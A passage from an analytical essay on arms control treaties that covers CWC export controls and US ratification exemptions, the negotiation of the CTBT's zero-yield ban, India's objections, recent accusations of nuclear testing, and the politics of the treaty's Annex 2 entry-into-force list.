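The group's members reply that the Convention requires such controls. Article I forbids a party to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VI obliges it to make sure that toxic chemicals under its jurisdiction are used only for permitted purposes. A government can hardly do either without checking its exports. The members add that licensing is not a ban and that they refuse only a small share of applications. They also note that membership of the CWC does not prove compliance. Syria is their best example, since the OPCW has now confirmed that the Assad government tried for years to mislead it about a secret program. The treaty's own monitoring of trade is not very reassuring either, since 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in the 2023 data showed discrepancies, though many of these are probably bookkeeping errors.

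Both sides have a point, but the critics' strongest evidence is a promise the group's members made in August 1992 to help conclude the negotiations. They said they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance with the Convention, but they have kept the controls. Members can say that "full compliance" was always the condition, but no body outside the group decides whether a given country has met it. The treaty is not much help, because it bars restrictions that are "incompatible" with its obligations without giving a test of incompatibility. India joined the group in 2018 after years outside it, which suggests that a country may find it easier to join the group than to have it abolished.

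In 2011 the Conference adopted a framework for carrying out Article XI, and the OPCW (2025) still reports on it every year. The framework has produced much practical help, such as training for chemists and laboratories, but it has not settled whether the export controls are lawful.

### The American exemptions

The Convention bars reservations to its articles, but the United States achieved something like a reservation through domestic law. When the Senate agreed to ratification in April 1997, one of its conditions was that no sample collected in the country would go to a foreign laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 wrote that condition into law. The act also allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

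Both rules conflict with the treaty. A party has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and it can already use managed access to protect its secrets. Samples from any country may go abroad to laboratories approved by the OPCW. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 states were approved for environmental samples. The American rule allows only laboratories on American soil to test American samples, so other parties must trust the inspected state's own institutions. Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a refusal would still violate the Convention. But a president could refuse anyway, and the Council would then have to decide whether to confront the United States.

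So far, the exemptions have mostly damaged the principle of equal obligations. No president is known to have used the power. Inspectors took samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and they can usually analyze samples on site. The exemptions would matter most in a challenge inspection, which no country has requested.

American critics of the law warned that other states would copy it. They usually cite India, which they say adopted a similar bar on sending samples abroad. There is little evidence of wider copying, and most parties seem to have passed laws without such clauses. Still, it would be hard for anyone, especially the United States, to criticize a state that copied the American text. A rule against reservations is therefore incomplete unless it also covers conditions of ratification and national legislation.

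The remedies in this table are possible changes for a future treaty, and none of them would require a different prohibition for different states.

| Inequality | Justification | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections fall on 80 states | Risk depends on plants and chemicals | Keep paying from the common budget |
| The ceiling of 20 favors the largest industries | It stops a few states from absorbing most inspections | Let the ceiling keep rising with the number of plants |
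| Few states can make a credible challenge request | An accusation needs evidence | Let the inspectorate propose short-notice visits itself |
| Industry seats favor large producers | They bear most of the inspections | Reassess who qualifies at fixed intervals |
| Non-parties face trade limits | The limits encourage them to join | Lift them automatically when a state joins |
| Some parties restrict exports to others | They must not assist a weapons program | Require reasons for refusals and allow an appeal to the Council |
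| US law permits refusals and keeps samples at home | National security and trade secrets | Ban domestic exemptions along with reservations |

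## Banning nuclear tests for states that have already tested

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions by every party but does not require any party to give up nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament between January 1994 and August 1996. They failed to reach the consensus the Conference requires, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The treaty had 188 signatures by October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it has not entered into force.

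### What Article I bans

Article I of the test ban treaty prohibits each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and may not encourage or take part in one anywhere else. The article does not mention the NPT's two classes of state, and its wording is the same for the United States, which had tested more than a thousand times, as for Fiji. The phrase "any other nuclear explosion" extends the ban to civilian uses such as excavation, so a state cannot justify a bomb test as engineering work.

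The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion or use the term "zero yield". Yield is the energy an explosion releases, which specialists express as a weight of TNT. Zero yield is a shared reading of Article I, under which a party may not set off any explosion, however small, that releases nuclear energy through a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association reports that all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT read the article this way. None of them offered to give up every kind of nuclear explosion when the talks began.

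### How five different limits became zero

The fullest history of the talks is Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson had campaigned for a test ban with Greenpeace before reporting on the talks from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organizations, and she interviewed several of the chief negotiators. She describes how the five nuclear-weapon states met privately to agree on a list of "activities not prohibited", while the other delegations mostly waited for the result.

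Much of the bargaining was about hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy. The American limit, equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, was much lower than the others and came from a safety standard. Designers counted a warhead as safe if an accidental blow, such as a bullet strike, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that limit.

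| State | What it first wanted to keep | Accepted zero yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yields up to 1.8 kg of TNT | 11 August 1995 |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kg, and occasional safety tests | September 1995 |
| Russia | Up to 10 tonnes | 14 May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes, and occasional safety tests | 10 August 1995 |
| China | Peaceful explosions, and perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on a limit | March 1996, for weapon tests |

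France's upper figure was more than 160,000 times the American one. Johnson attributes the failure to agree to unequal technology, distrust and rivalry. The same limit was not useful to every state. France still needed data for its computer simulations that very small explosions could not supply. China feared that any loophole would benefit the more advanced laboratories most.

France and Britain also wanted a right to test the safety of their weapons in "exceptional circumstances", perhaps once every five or ten years. They argued that, unlike the United States and Russia, they had too few types of weapon to retire a doubtful one. The other delegations replied that nobody could verify that a safety test was not also being used to improve a design. India and Pakistan said that states should get rid of unsafe weapons instead. France and Britain withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995, just before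 a conference to decide whether to extend the NPT.

That conference made the NPT permanent on 11 May, partly in return for a promise to finish the test ban by 1996. Four days later China exploded a bomb. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. The Pentagon was pressing for the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tonnes. Many states without nuclear weapons felt cheated, and at a meeting in Geneva on 27 June their opposition to allowing tests of any size hardened. Delegates increasingly said that the treaty must be "non-discriminatory", which Johnson takes to mean that it should give the nuclear powers no new privileges.

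Scientists also weakened the case for allowing small tests. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would let a state study fusion and partly check new warhead designs. The JASON group, which advises the US government, concluded that tests below a kiloton would add little to the safety of existing weapons. Together these findings implied that a 500-tonne limit would be more useful for designing new weapons than for maintaining existing ones.

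By then, France's test plans had set off boycotts and demonstrations in many countries, and the White House was receiving a flood of letters. France announced on 10 August that it would accept a ban with no exceptions, in wording that Australia had proposed in March. President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain, which had no test site of its own, followed within weeks. Russia was angry at the decision and did not formally accept a zero-yield ban until the following May.

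Johnson credits the outcome mainly to public protest, along with divisions among the five and among American agencies. As a campaigner, she had reason to emphasise protest, and French diplomats have claimed credit for France. The timing supports her, since the US government was still debating a 500-tonne limit in June. But zero yield had also become easier to accept for France and the United States, the first two governments to back it. France's last tests were meant to give its laboratories the data they lacked. Clinton attached six "safeguards", including long-term funding for research on the stockpile, the ability to resume testing, and a readiness to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon.

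Russia and Britain made similar statements. Every party has the same right to withdraw if events jeopardize its "supreme interests", but only a state with nuclear weapons can cite doubts about one of its weapons as a reason to leave.

China held out longest, because it wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. It argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever, and proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states should conduct such explosions, under international monitoring. The treaty would then have given those states a right that other members lacked. India, which had called its 1974 test peaceful, proposed extending the right to states that had already conducted a peaceful explosion. Opponents pointed out that a nuclear device for moving earth is hardly distinguishable from a bomb, and that even a remote prospect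 of permission would give weapons laboratories a reason to keep designing nuclear devices.

Canada and China eventually agreed on a compromise, now in Article VIII, that gave China a mention of peaceful nuclear explosions in the text but kept the ban complete. Any party may ask a review conference to consider permitting such explosions. The conference can recommend an amendment only by consensus, and the parties must then adopt it by consensus at a second conference. Every party therefore has the same right to request a review and block an amendment.

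### What experienced states can still do

The states that accepted the test ban had very different testing records. By the usual published counts, six states had carried out 2,046 tests before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

| State | Tests by September 1996 | Most recent test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
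| United Kingdom | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| India | 1 | 1974 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had conducted 85 percent of all nuclear tests, while about 180 other countries had conducted none. The number of tests varies slightly with how explosions fired together are counted, but the proportions don't change.

A state can keep learning about its weapons without exploding them. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium in an amount or arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Scientists can measure how the metal behaves under shock, for instance whether old plutonium still compresses as it should. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the treaty does not ban such work. The US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments in November 1995, while the treaty was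 still under negotiation, and Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticized the plan in Geneva.

Laboratories put measurements like these into computer programs that calculate each stage of a detonation. They check a program by running it on a weapon that has been exploded and comparing the result with the record. American scientists have a thousand such records. A latecomer, meaning a state without the capability when the freeze begins, may lawfully buy the same computers and do the same experiments. But it has few or no explosions to check its calculations against, so it can't tell how far to trust them.

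France is the best evidence for this. It had carried out 204 tests by mid-1995, yet its nuclear establishment insisted that it could not develop effective simulation without more explosions or large hydronuclear experiments. Weapons laboratories usually want more tests, so this claim deserves some skepticism. Even so, the French government accepted serious diplomatic and commercial damage to carry out its last six tests. If 204 tests seemed too few to France, India's single test was a very weak basis for simulation.

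A test ban disadvantages latecomers mostly in advanced weapons. A latecomer can build a simple fission bomb with some confidence without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. An untested thermonuclear weapon or small missile warhead would be much harder to trust. This is also why some American experts oppose new US tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported their view that other states would then test too and get a chance to catch up. They evidently think the freeze on testing preserves an American lead.

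Negotiators had ways to narrow the gap between states that had tested and states that had not. Indonesia proposed banning every kind of weapon test, including simulation, but inspectors could hardly have distinguished a weapons calculation from other work on the same computer. Iran proposed closing the test sites, which was easier to check and would have applied to every state, though the burden would have fallen almost entirely on those with sites. Several non-aligned states supported the proposal. The United States, speaking in effect for all five nuclear powers, refused on the grounds that the sites were also research laboratories. France nevertheless dismantled its own sites in the Pacific. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test, but the nuclear powers and Australia said these would be hard to define.

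### India's objection to the scope

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and India supported the new test-ban negotiations in 1994. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, found that India's early concerns were largely about technical matters such as the yield limit and equal verification. India mentioned disarmament only vaguely. Its position hardened after May 1995, when the NPT was made permanent without a deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm.

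Diplomats call the spread of weapons to new states horizontal proliferation, and the improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. India argued that the draft treaty addressed horizontal proliferation but neglected vertical proliferation. In its view, states with long test records would keep their weapons and refine them in the laboratory, while other states would lose the means to catch up. India wanted to ban subcritical and laboratory tests as well, and to tie the treaty to the elimination of all nuclear weapons within ten years. Without that link, it believed, the test ban would add to the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states instead of helping to end it.

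The nuclear powers would not accept a timetable for disarmament. The treaty's preamble describes an end to testing as a step toward disarmament, but preambles impose no duties. The conference accepted only one part of the treaty language India proposed in January 1996, a clause under which review conferences consider whether the preamble's purposes are being met. On 20 June, India announced that it could not join a treaty that "is not conceived as a measure toward universal nuclear disarmament". It also cited its own security for the first time. By September, India was even angrier about the list of states that had to ratify, and it was vowing never to sign "this unequal Treaty".

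The ban does place some limits on the nuclear powers. John Holum, who directed the US arms control agency, told the Conference that it would stop them from pursuing advanced new weapons. A coalition of nongovernmental groups still argued in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) that the ban impedes new warhead designs. Cochran and Paine's findings support this, because the small explosions that the five had wanted were useful for developing such designs. But an experienced state can still modify a tested design and estimate the effect, and the Clinton safeguards were meant to preserve the people and laboratories that do this work. India was right that the ban favored the nuclear powers, though it understated what they were giving up.

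Critics also reply that India wanted to keep its own option to test, and much evidence supports this. In late 1995 American intelligence saw what looked like test preparations in Rajasthan, which the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, apparently called off. Other non-aligned states would probably have supported strong disarmament language in the preamble. But India instead made the timetable a condition of the treaty's entry into force, which Johnson reads as preparing a reason to refuse. The wording India proposed in 1995 to tighten the ban would, by her account, have allowed peaceful explosions.

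India tested several devices in May 1998, and its government immediately said that it might accept some of the treaty's undertakings. That September it told the United Nations that it was ready to bring talks on joining to a successful conclusion. The treaty still had the same scope and no disarmament timetable, but India now had test data of its own. Mistry also points to domestic politics, including the 1996 election and a new governing party in 1998, so calculation about testing was not the only cause of the shift. India has still not signed.

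A self-interested argument can still be correct, and states with no bomb program also made this one. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, complained that advanced countries give up an activity once they no longer need it, and then ban it for everyone else. Mexico and most of the non-aligned states that had shared India's complaint still signed the treaty. They seem to have decided that ending the explosions was worthwhile even on those terms.

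### Accusations and threats to test again

The treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026), says its monitoring network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima explosion, but roughly the limit the Pentagon wanted for permitted tests in 1995. The experiments that the five nuclear-weapon states once bargained over were far smaller. On-site inspections could help with suspicious small events, but they cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

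The United States has long suspected Russia of exploiting that gap. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing zero yield, which Russia denied. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory. At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy tests the weapons, and that some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), Russia also threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

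On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the event near the Lop Nur test site had a magnitude of 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

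China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the charge in an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), citing the CTBTO's first statement as support. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson later called the charge "entirely groundless". China has also accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

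On 17 February, the CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but it could not confidently identify their cause from those data alone. This does not support the American charge, but it does not clear China either, since a decoupled explosion would be hard to identify. No other government had confirmed the allegation when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared that same day. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize decoupled tests.

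The threats continued into the autumn. On 24 September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that American preparations for nuclear tests would force Russia to respond, according to RT's *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026). On 9 October, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that no state was openly violating the treaty. He urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show compliance, an idea that some governments had dismissed as premature in 2005.

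A clearer definition in Article I would have helped only a little. It could have settled whether a hydronuclear experiment counts as an explosion, so that later governments didn't have to rely on statements made in 1995 and 1996. But a test with a yield of hundreds of tonnes would break the treaty on any reading, so the dispute with China is about what happened. Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" also shows how an equal ban can fail, because a government that believes its rivals are cheating can present its own tests as a return to equality.

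### Removing weapons and freezing knowledge

The CWC and the CTBT each impose the same prohibition on every party, but only the CWC requires states to destroy the weapons they already have. The CTBT bans further tests, which preserves existing advantages. The United States keeps its warheads and the records of its 1,030 tests, while a state that has never tested may not start.

A government gains little lasting advantage by making more chemical weapons just before a treaty requires it to destroy them all. Before a freeze on testing, however, each additional test adds to what a state may keep. China went on testing during the test-ban negotiations, and France broke its own moratorium to finish a last series. Drafters of a freeze therefore have to consider what states will do between the first serious talks and the day the ban begins. An early moratorium on the same terms for everyone would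 reduce what states gain by rushing.

A freeze is easier for the leading states to accept because it only limits future gains and lets them keep the lead they already have. For the same reason, a latecomer will ask whether disarmament will follow. The CWC sets a deadline for destroying existing weapons, but the CTBT has no deadline for disarmament, and the nuclear powers refused to add one.

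## Choosing whose ratification brings the test ban into force

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it becomes legally binding. The CWC needed ratification by any 65 states, followed by a wait of 180 days. Article XIV of the CTBT sets the same wait but requires ratification by all 44 states listed in the treaty's Annex 2. A single missing ratification keeps the treaty from binding anyone, and nine are still missing after 30 years. The ban itself is the same for every party, but the list gives only those 44 states the power to block its entry into force.

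### How the formula produced 44 names

Annex 2 lists every state that passes three tests. The first is membership of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996. The Conference had admitted 23 new members the day before, including Israel and North Korea, so a date two days earlier would have left Israel off the list. Johnson records that the admissions raised the number of formal negotiators from 38 to 61.

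The second test is whether the state has a nuclear reactor. It must appear in one of two tables published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one of power reactors (April 1996) and one of research reactors (December 1995). Having a reactor is weak evidence that a state could make a bomb, but the tables already existed, so nobody could accuse the negotiators of writing them for this purpose.

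The third test is formal participation in the Conference's 1996 session. According to an analysis of the annex published by the Federation of American Scientists, this excluded Yugoslavia. The Conference still kept a Yugoslav seat but let none of the successor states use it, and naming Yugoslavia might have implied recognition of the government in Belgrade. Johnson says the test also excluded Iraq, because Washington did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by refusing to ratify. The Federation's analysis mentions only Yugoslavia, but ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, supports Johnson on the motive, reporting that Washington objected "vociferously" when it discovered Iraq among the Conference's new members.

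According to the same analysis, the formula was meant to satisfy two groups of governments. Several governments insisted on ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states and the three "threshold" states, India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and had nuclear weapons or the means to make them. Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. The formula produced a list that included the eight and 36 other states.

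Most of the additions did nothing to stop testing. Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, counts 35 of the 44 as non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT, which already forbids them to have a bomb to test. The list left out reactor states that had no seat in the Conference, although Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, describes the 44 as essentially all the states that had reactors at the time. Armenia, the Czech Republic, Kazakhstan, Lithuania and Slovenia all had working power reactors in 1996 but are not on the list. Slovakia is listed because it had a seat. Kazakhstan had even inherited the Soviet Union's main test site, so a list seriously based on capability would hardly have left it out while including Bangladesh and Zaire.

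These omissions did no harm, since all five states ratified between 1997 and 2006. The additions have done harm, because neither Egypt nor Iran has ratified. Neither was among the eight states that anyone insisted on, and the NPT already bars both from making nuclear weapons. They are on the list because the formula had to look neutral.

### What each government wanted

The negotiators left entry into force until late, assuming that it would be settled easily, as it had been with the CWC. By the spring of 1996 their positions on it were far apart.

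| Government | Rule it wanted | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The five nuclear-weapon states, with a way to waive other names | Bind its nuclear rivals without letting others hold up the treaty |
| Russia | 65 states, including all with reactors | Make sure of China, and bind the threshold states |
| United Kingdom | A strict list, in several versions | Bind the threshold states |
| China | All Conference members and all reactor states | Bind India without giving it equal status |
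| France | A strict list at first, later something closer to the American rule | Delay at first, then an agreement |
| Pakistan and Egypt | A list that included India (Pakistan) or Israel (Egypt) | Bind a regional rival |
| Israel | A long list | Avoid being singled out as a nuclear power |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 states | Start early, then press the rest to join |
| Japan | Any 30 states | The same |
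| India | A ten-year disarmament commitment first; from August, any 65 states | Tie the ban to disarmament, then escape the list |

The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. Johnson replies that the NPT and the 1963 treaty banning tests everywhere except underground both started with few members and grew. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and by then the treaty was well established. But India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states Weston had in mind, never joined the NPT, so its history also supports his argument.

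The United States proposed two ways to bring the treaty into force despite a holdout. Under the first, it would take effect once 95 percent of the listed states had ratified. Under the second, if the treaty was not in force two years after it opened for signature and all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, the ratifiers could hold a "waiver conference" to set aside the remaining requirements. Mexico objected that this gave the five a veto even over the waiver, and called it "multi-hostage taking". China made the opposite complaint, that singling out the five discriminated against them. Both objections arose because a state whose ratification is essential can block the treaty and is blamed when it does.

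In March 1996 Britain suggested requiring ratification by every state on the IAEA's list that had no legal obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, which meant exactly the eight. India and Israel objected to being singled out. Japan and South Africa feared that the treaty would seem to recognize three new nuclear powers, and Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that appeared to legitimize Israel's weapons. Negotiators therefore needed a formula that included all eight without identifying them as a group.

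The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, tried another disguised criterion in his draft of 28 May, which required ratification by the 37 states that would host certain stations or laboratories of the treaty's monitoring network. The argument was that hosting a station showed commitment to the treaty. India, one of the 37, responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the network, before the treaty was finished.

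Ramaker had offered a fallback on 20 June. If the 37 had not all ratified within five years, but at least 75 states had, the treaty would take effect automatically 180 days later. Any ratifier could first ask for a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority, and a state that disagreed could postpone its own entry. The United States, India, Israel and Japan showed interest. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it outright. At an evening meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook", and India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, replied that India was no longer a colony. When delegations were asked whether they could accept the strict version, only India refused. Two days later Ramaker issued the list of 44.

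Agreement probably did not depend on the strict list. Ramaker feared that China and Russia would reject any draft without the three threshold states. But China's negotiator never called this point a treaty-breaker, though he used that term for others. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if Geneva failed, the five should conclude the treaty among themselves and open it to the rest. This is one person's recollection of a paper that most negotiators never saw, but if it is accurate, Moscow could have accepted a treaty without India. Weston received instructions from the G7 summit at Lyon at the end of June to be more flexible, but they came too late to matter. His government had apparently reasoned that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would sign and leave India isolated. Pakistan voted for the treaty but has never signed it.

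### Whether the list coerced India

In *Statement Re* (1996), India's foreign minister, I.K. Gujral, told parliament on 26 August that the negotiators had "suddenly introduced" the clause after India had refused the text. Four days later in New York, Ambassador Prakash Shah said that the clause denied India its sovereign right of consent and contained "an element of implied coercion", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). He added that it gave 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

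Gujral's chronology is right about the 44 names but misleading about the requirement that India ratify. The draft of 28 May already included that requirement, three weeks before Ghose announced on 20 June that India could not join. Because the negotiators kept an existing requirement rather than adding one after India refused, they can be accused of bad judgment but not of bad faith.

The law of treaties offers a fairly clear test of coercion. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If the other 43 states had all ratified, the CTBT would still not be in force, and India would still be free to test and would owe the organization no money or access. India's legal position changes only if India itself signs or ratifies. Article 52 of the convention recognizes coercion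 of a state only through the threat or use of force, and nobody threatened India with force.

The negotiating committee's report also noted that Article XIV placed no binding obligation on a non-party, whether or not the treaty needed its ratification to enter into force. India had worried about the article's provision for later conferences, which may decide on "measures" to speed up ratification. Ramaker assured India that the term did not refer to Security Council measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force.

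So the charge of coercion fails legally, and "unwanted veto" is a much better description. The clause binds the ratifiers, who agreed to wait for India, and gives India the power to make them wait. India disliked the blame that came with this power, since every other government could now hold it responsible for the treaty's failure. That is real political pressure, but states put as much on each other over most treaties.

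According to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, India also argued that such a clause was unprecedented. The 1963 test ban had needed ratification by three named states, and the NPT by three named states plus any 40 others, but the named states were the treaties' own sponsors. The new clause differed in naming a state that had already announced its refusal.

On 8 August India proposed the CWC's rule of 65 ratifications and dropped its demand that a disarmament timetable come first. India would almost certainly have stayed out because it objected to the treaty's scope, but this rule would have let the others go ahead. A former adviser to New Zealand's government argues in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, that India had been willing to let them do so until the clause appeared. Ghose's threat to block consensus unless the clause changed fits that account, though India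 was also still attacking the rest of the text. The United States and Russia refused to reopen the text because they feared it would unravel. But as Indian newspapers noted, they did reopen it for China, which wanted a higher voting threshold for inspections.

### The test ban under other rules

Ratification dates show when the test ban would have entered into force under each rejected rule. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* gives them for every state except Russia, whose date, 30 June 2000, is in the US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012). Gabon was the 65th state to ratify, on 20 September 2000. Under the CWC's rule, which sets entry into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, the test ban would have taken effect on 19 March 2001.

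The table applies the same 180-day wait to the other proposals. It also includes a list cut down to the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, which are the original eight and North Korea.

| Rule | Condition met | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states (Japan) | 19 March 1999 | 15 September 1999 |
| Any 60 states (Australia, Indonesia) | 12 July 2000 | 8 January 2001 |
| Any 65 states (CWC rule, India) | 20 September 2000 | 19 March 2001 |
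| Any 75 states after five years, if no ratifier asks for a conference (Ramaker) | 14 March 2001 | 23 March 2002 |
| 40 states including the five nuclear-weapon states (Sweden) | Never | – |
| The five, then a waiver conference (United States) | Never | – |
| 95 percent of the 44 | Never; at most 36 of the 42 needed | – |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | Never; at most three | – |
| All 44 (Annex 2) | Never; at most 36 | – |

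Every rule that set a numerical threshold would have brought the treaty into force by early 2002, but those that named a nuclear-armed state would all have failed. The waiver that the United States designed could never have been used, because it required all five nuclear-weapon states to ratify first, and China and the United States have not done so. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999.

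Cutting the list to nine states would not have helped either. Of those nine, only France and the United Kingdom have ratified the treaty. China, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification but remains a signatory, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The shorter list would drop Egypt and Iran, which is an improvement, but it would still be seven ratifications short.

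These dates assume that governments would have ratified when they did even under a different rule, which may be wrong. They ratified knowing that the treaty would not bind them until all 44 had done so, and some might have been more cautious if it would have taken effect sooner. Russia in particular might have waited for the United States. But the result hardly depends on the nuclear powers. If France, Britain and Russia had all held back, the 65th ratification would have been Kenya's, on 30 November 2000, and the treaty would have taken effect on 29 May 2001, ten weeks later than if they had ratified when they did.

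It is harder to judge how useful such a treaty would have been. On 19 March 2001 it would have bound 75 states, including France, Britain and Russia, but none of the other nuclear-armed states, which is roughly what Weston had warned of. Still, it would have allowed inspections on the territory of three nuclear powers and made leaving harder. A party must give six months' notice, with its reasons, before withdrawing, whereas Russia only had to revoke a ratification that had never taken effect.

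### The chemical weapons ban under a list

Conversely, suppose the CWC had a clause like the test ban's Article XIV. In fact, its 65th ratification, on 31 October 1996, set it to enter into force 180 days later, although neither Russia nor the United States, the two largest holders of chemical weapons, had ratified. The Clinton administration then told the Senate that the United States would be shut out of important posts and decisions if the treaty began without it. The United States ratified in the last days of April 1997, and Russia followed in November.

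Suppose the CWC had required ratification by every Conference member with a chemical industry, using the same membership date as the CTBT's list. Egypt, Israel and North Korea were all members with chemical plants. All three are still outside the CWC, so any one of them could have kept the treaty from entering into force to this day. An earlier date, before the Conference admitted Israel and North Korea, would still have included Egypt. Even without those three on the list, the treaty would have had to wait for Syria until 2013. The United States and Russia might have destroyed their weapons anyway, but without a treaty deadline or OPCW inspectors to verify the destruction.

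Johnson concludes that a flexible clause can create more pressure to join than a rigid one, because the regime starts and outsiders are worse off for staying out. The American ratification of the CWC in 1997 is good evidence for this, but the argument applies only partly to nuclear testing. A state outside the CWC loses trade in some chemicals, while a state outside a working test ban would lose a vote and some jobs in Vienna. The Senate might have rejected the CTBT in any case, but under Japan's rule the treaty would have been in force for a month by the time of the vote, and the administration could have used the argument that had worked two years earlier.

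### Where ratification stands

On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Another nine states have signed but not ratified. Of the 179 ratifiers, 35 are on the Annex 2 list. The ratifications by the other 144, including Tonga, have not brought the treaty closer to entry into force.

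| Annex 2 states | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 | Including France and the United Kingdom |
| Signed, not ratified | 6 | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Not signed | 3 | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The total of 35 is one lower than in 2012, when Indonesia became the most recent Annex 2 state to ratify. Russia's parliament passed a law withdrawing ratification in 2023, and GKToday's *Comprehensive NuclearTestBan Treaty* dates the final step to 2 November. Russia's stated reason was that the United States had never ratified. A long wait gives ratifiers time to change their minds, which the designers of the list do not seem to have considered. The Arms Control Association reported in September 2026 that progress with the nine had "ground to a halt".

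Article XIV provides a weak remedy for delay. Three years after the treaty opened for signature, a majority of ratifiers could ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on how to speed up ratification. The conference decides by consensus, and only on measures "consistent with international law", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. Ratifiers have met this way roughly every two years since 1999. *Beyond Article XIV* (Johnson 2003) recounts that South Africa, Israel and Egypt were still arguing over a reference to the NPT at the last minute of the 2003 meeting. The conferences keep ministers discussing the treaty and may have helped to persuade some of the smaller states to ratify, but none of the 44 states whose ratification is required has ratified since Indonesia.

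### What operates without entry into force

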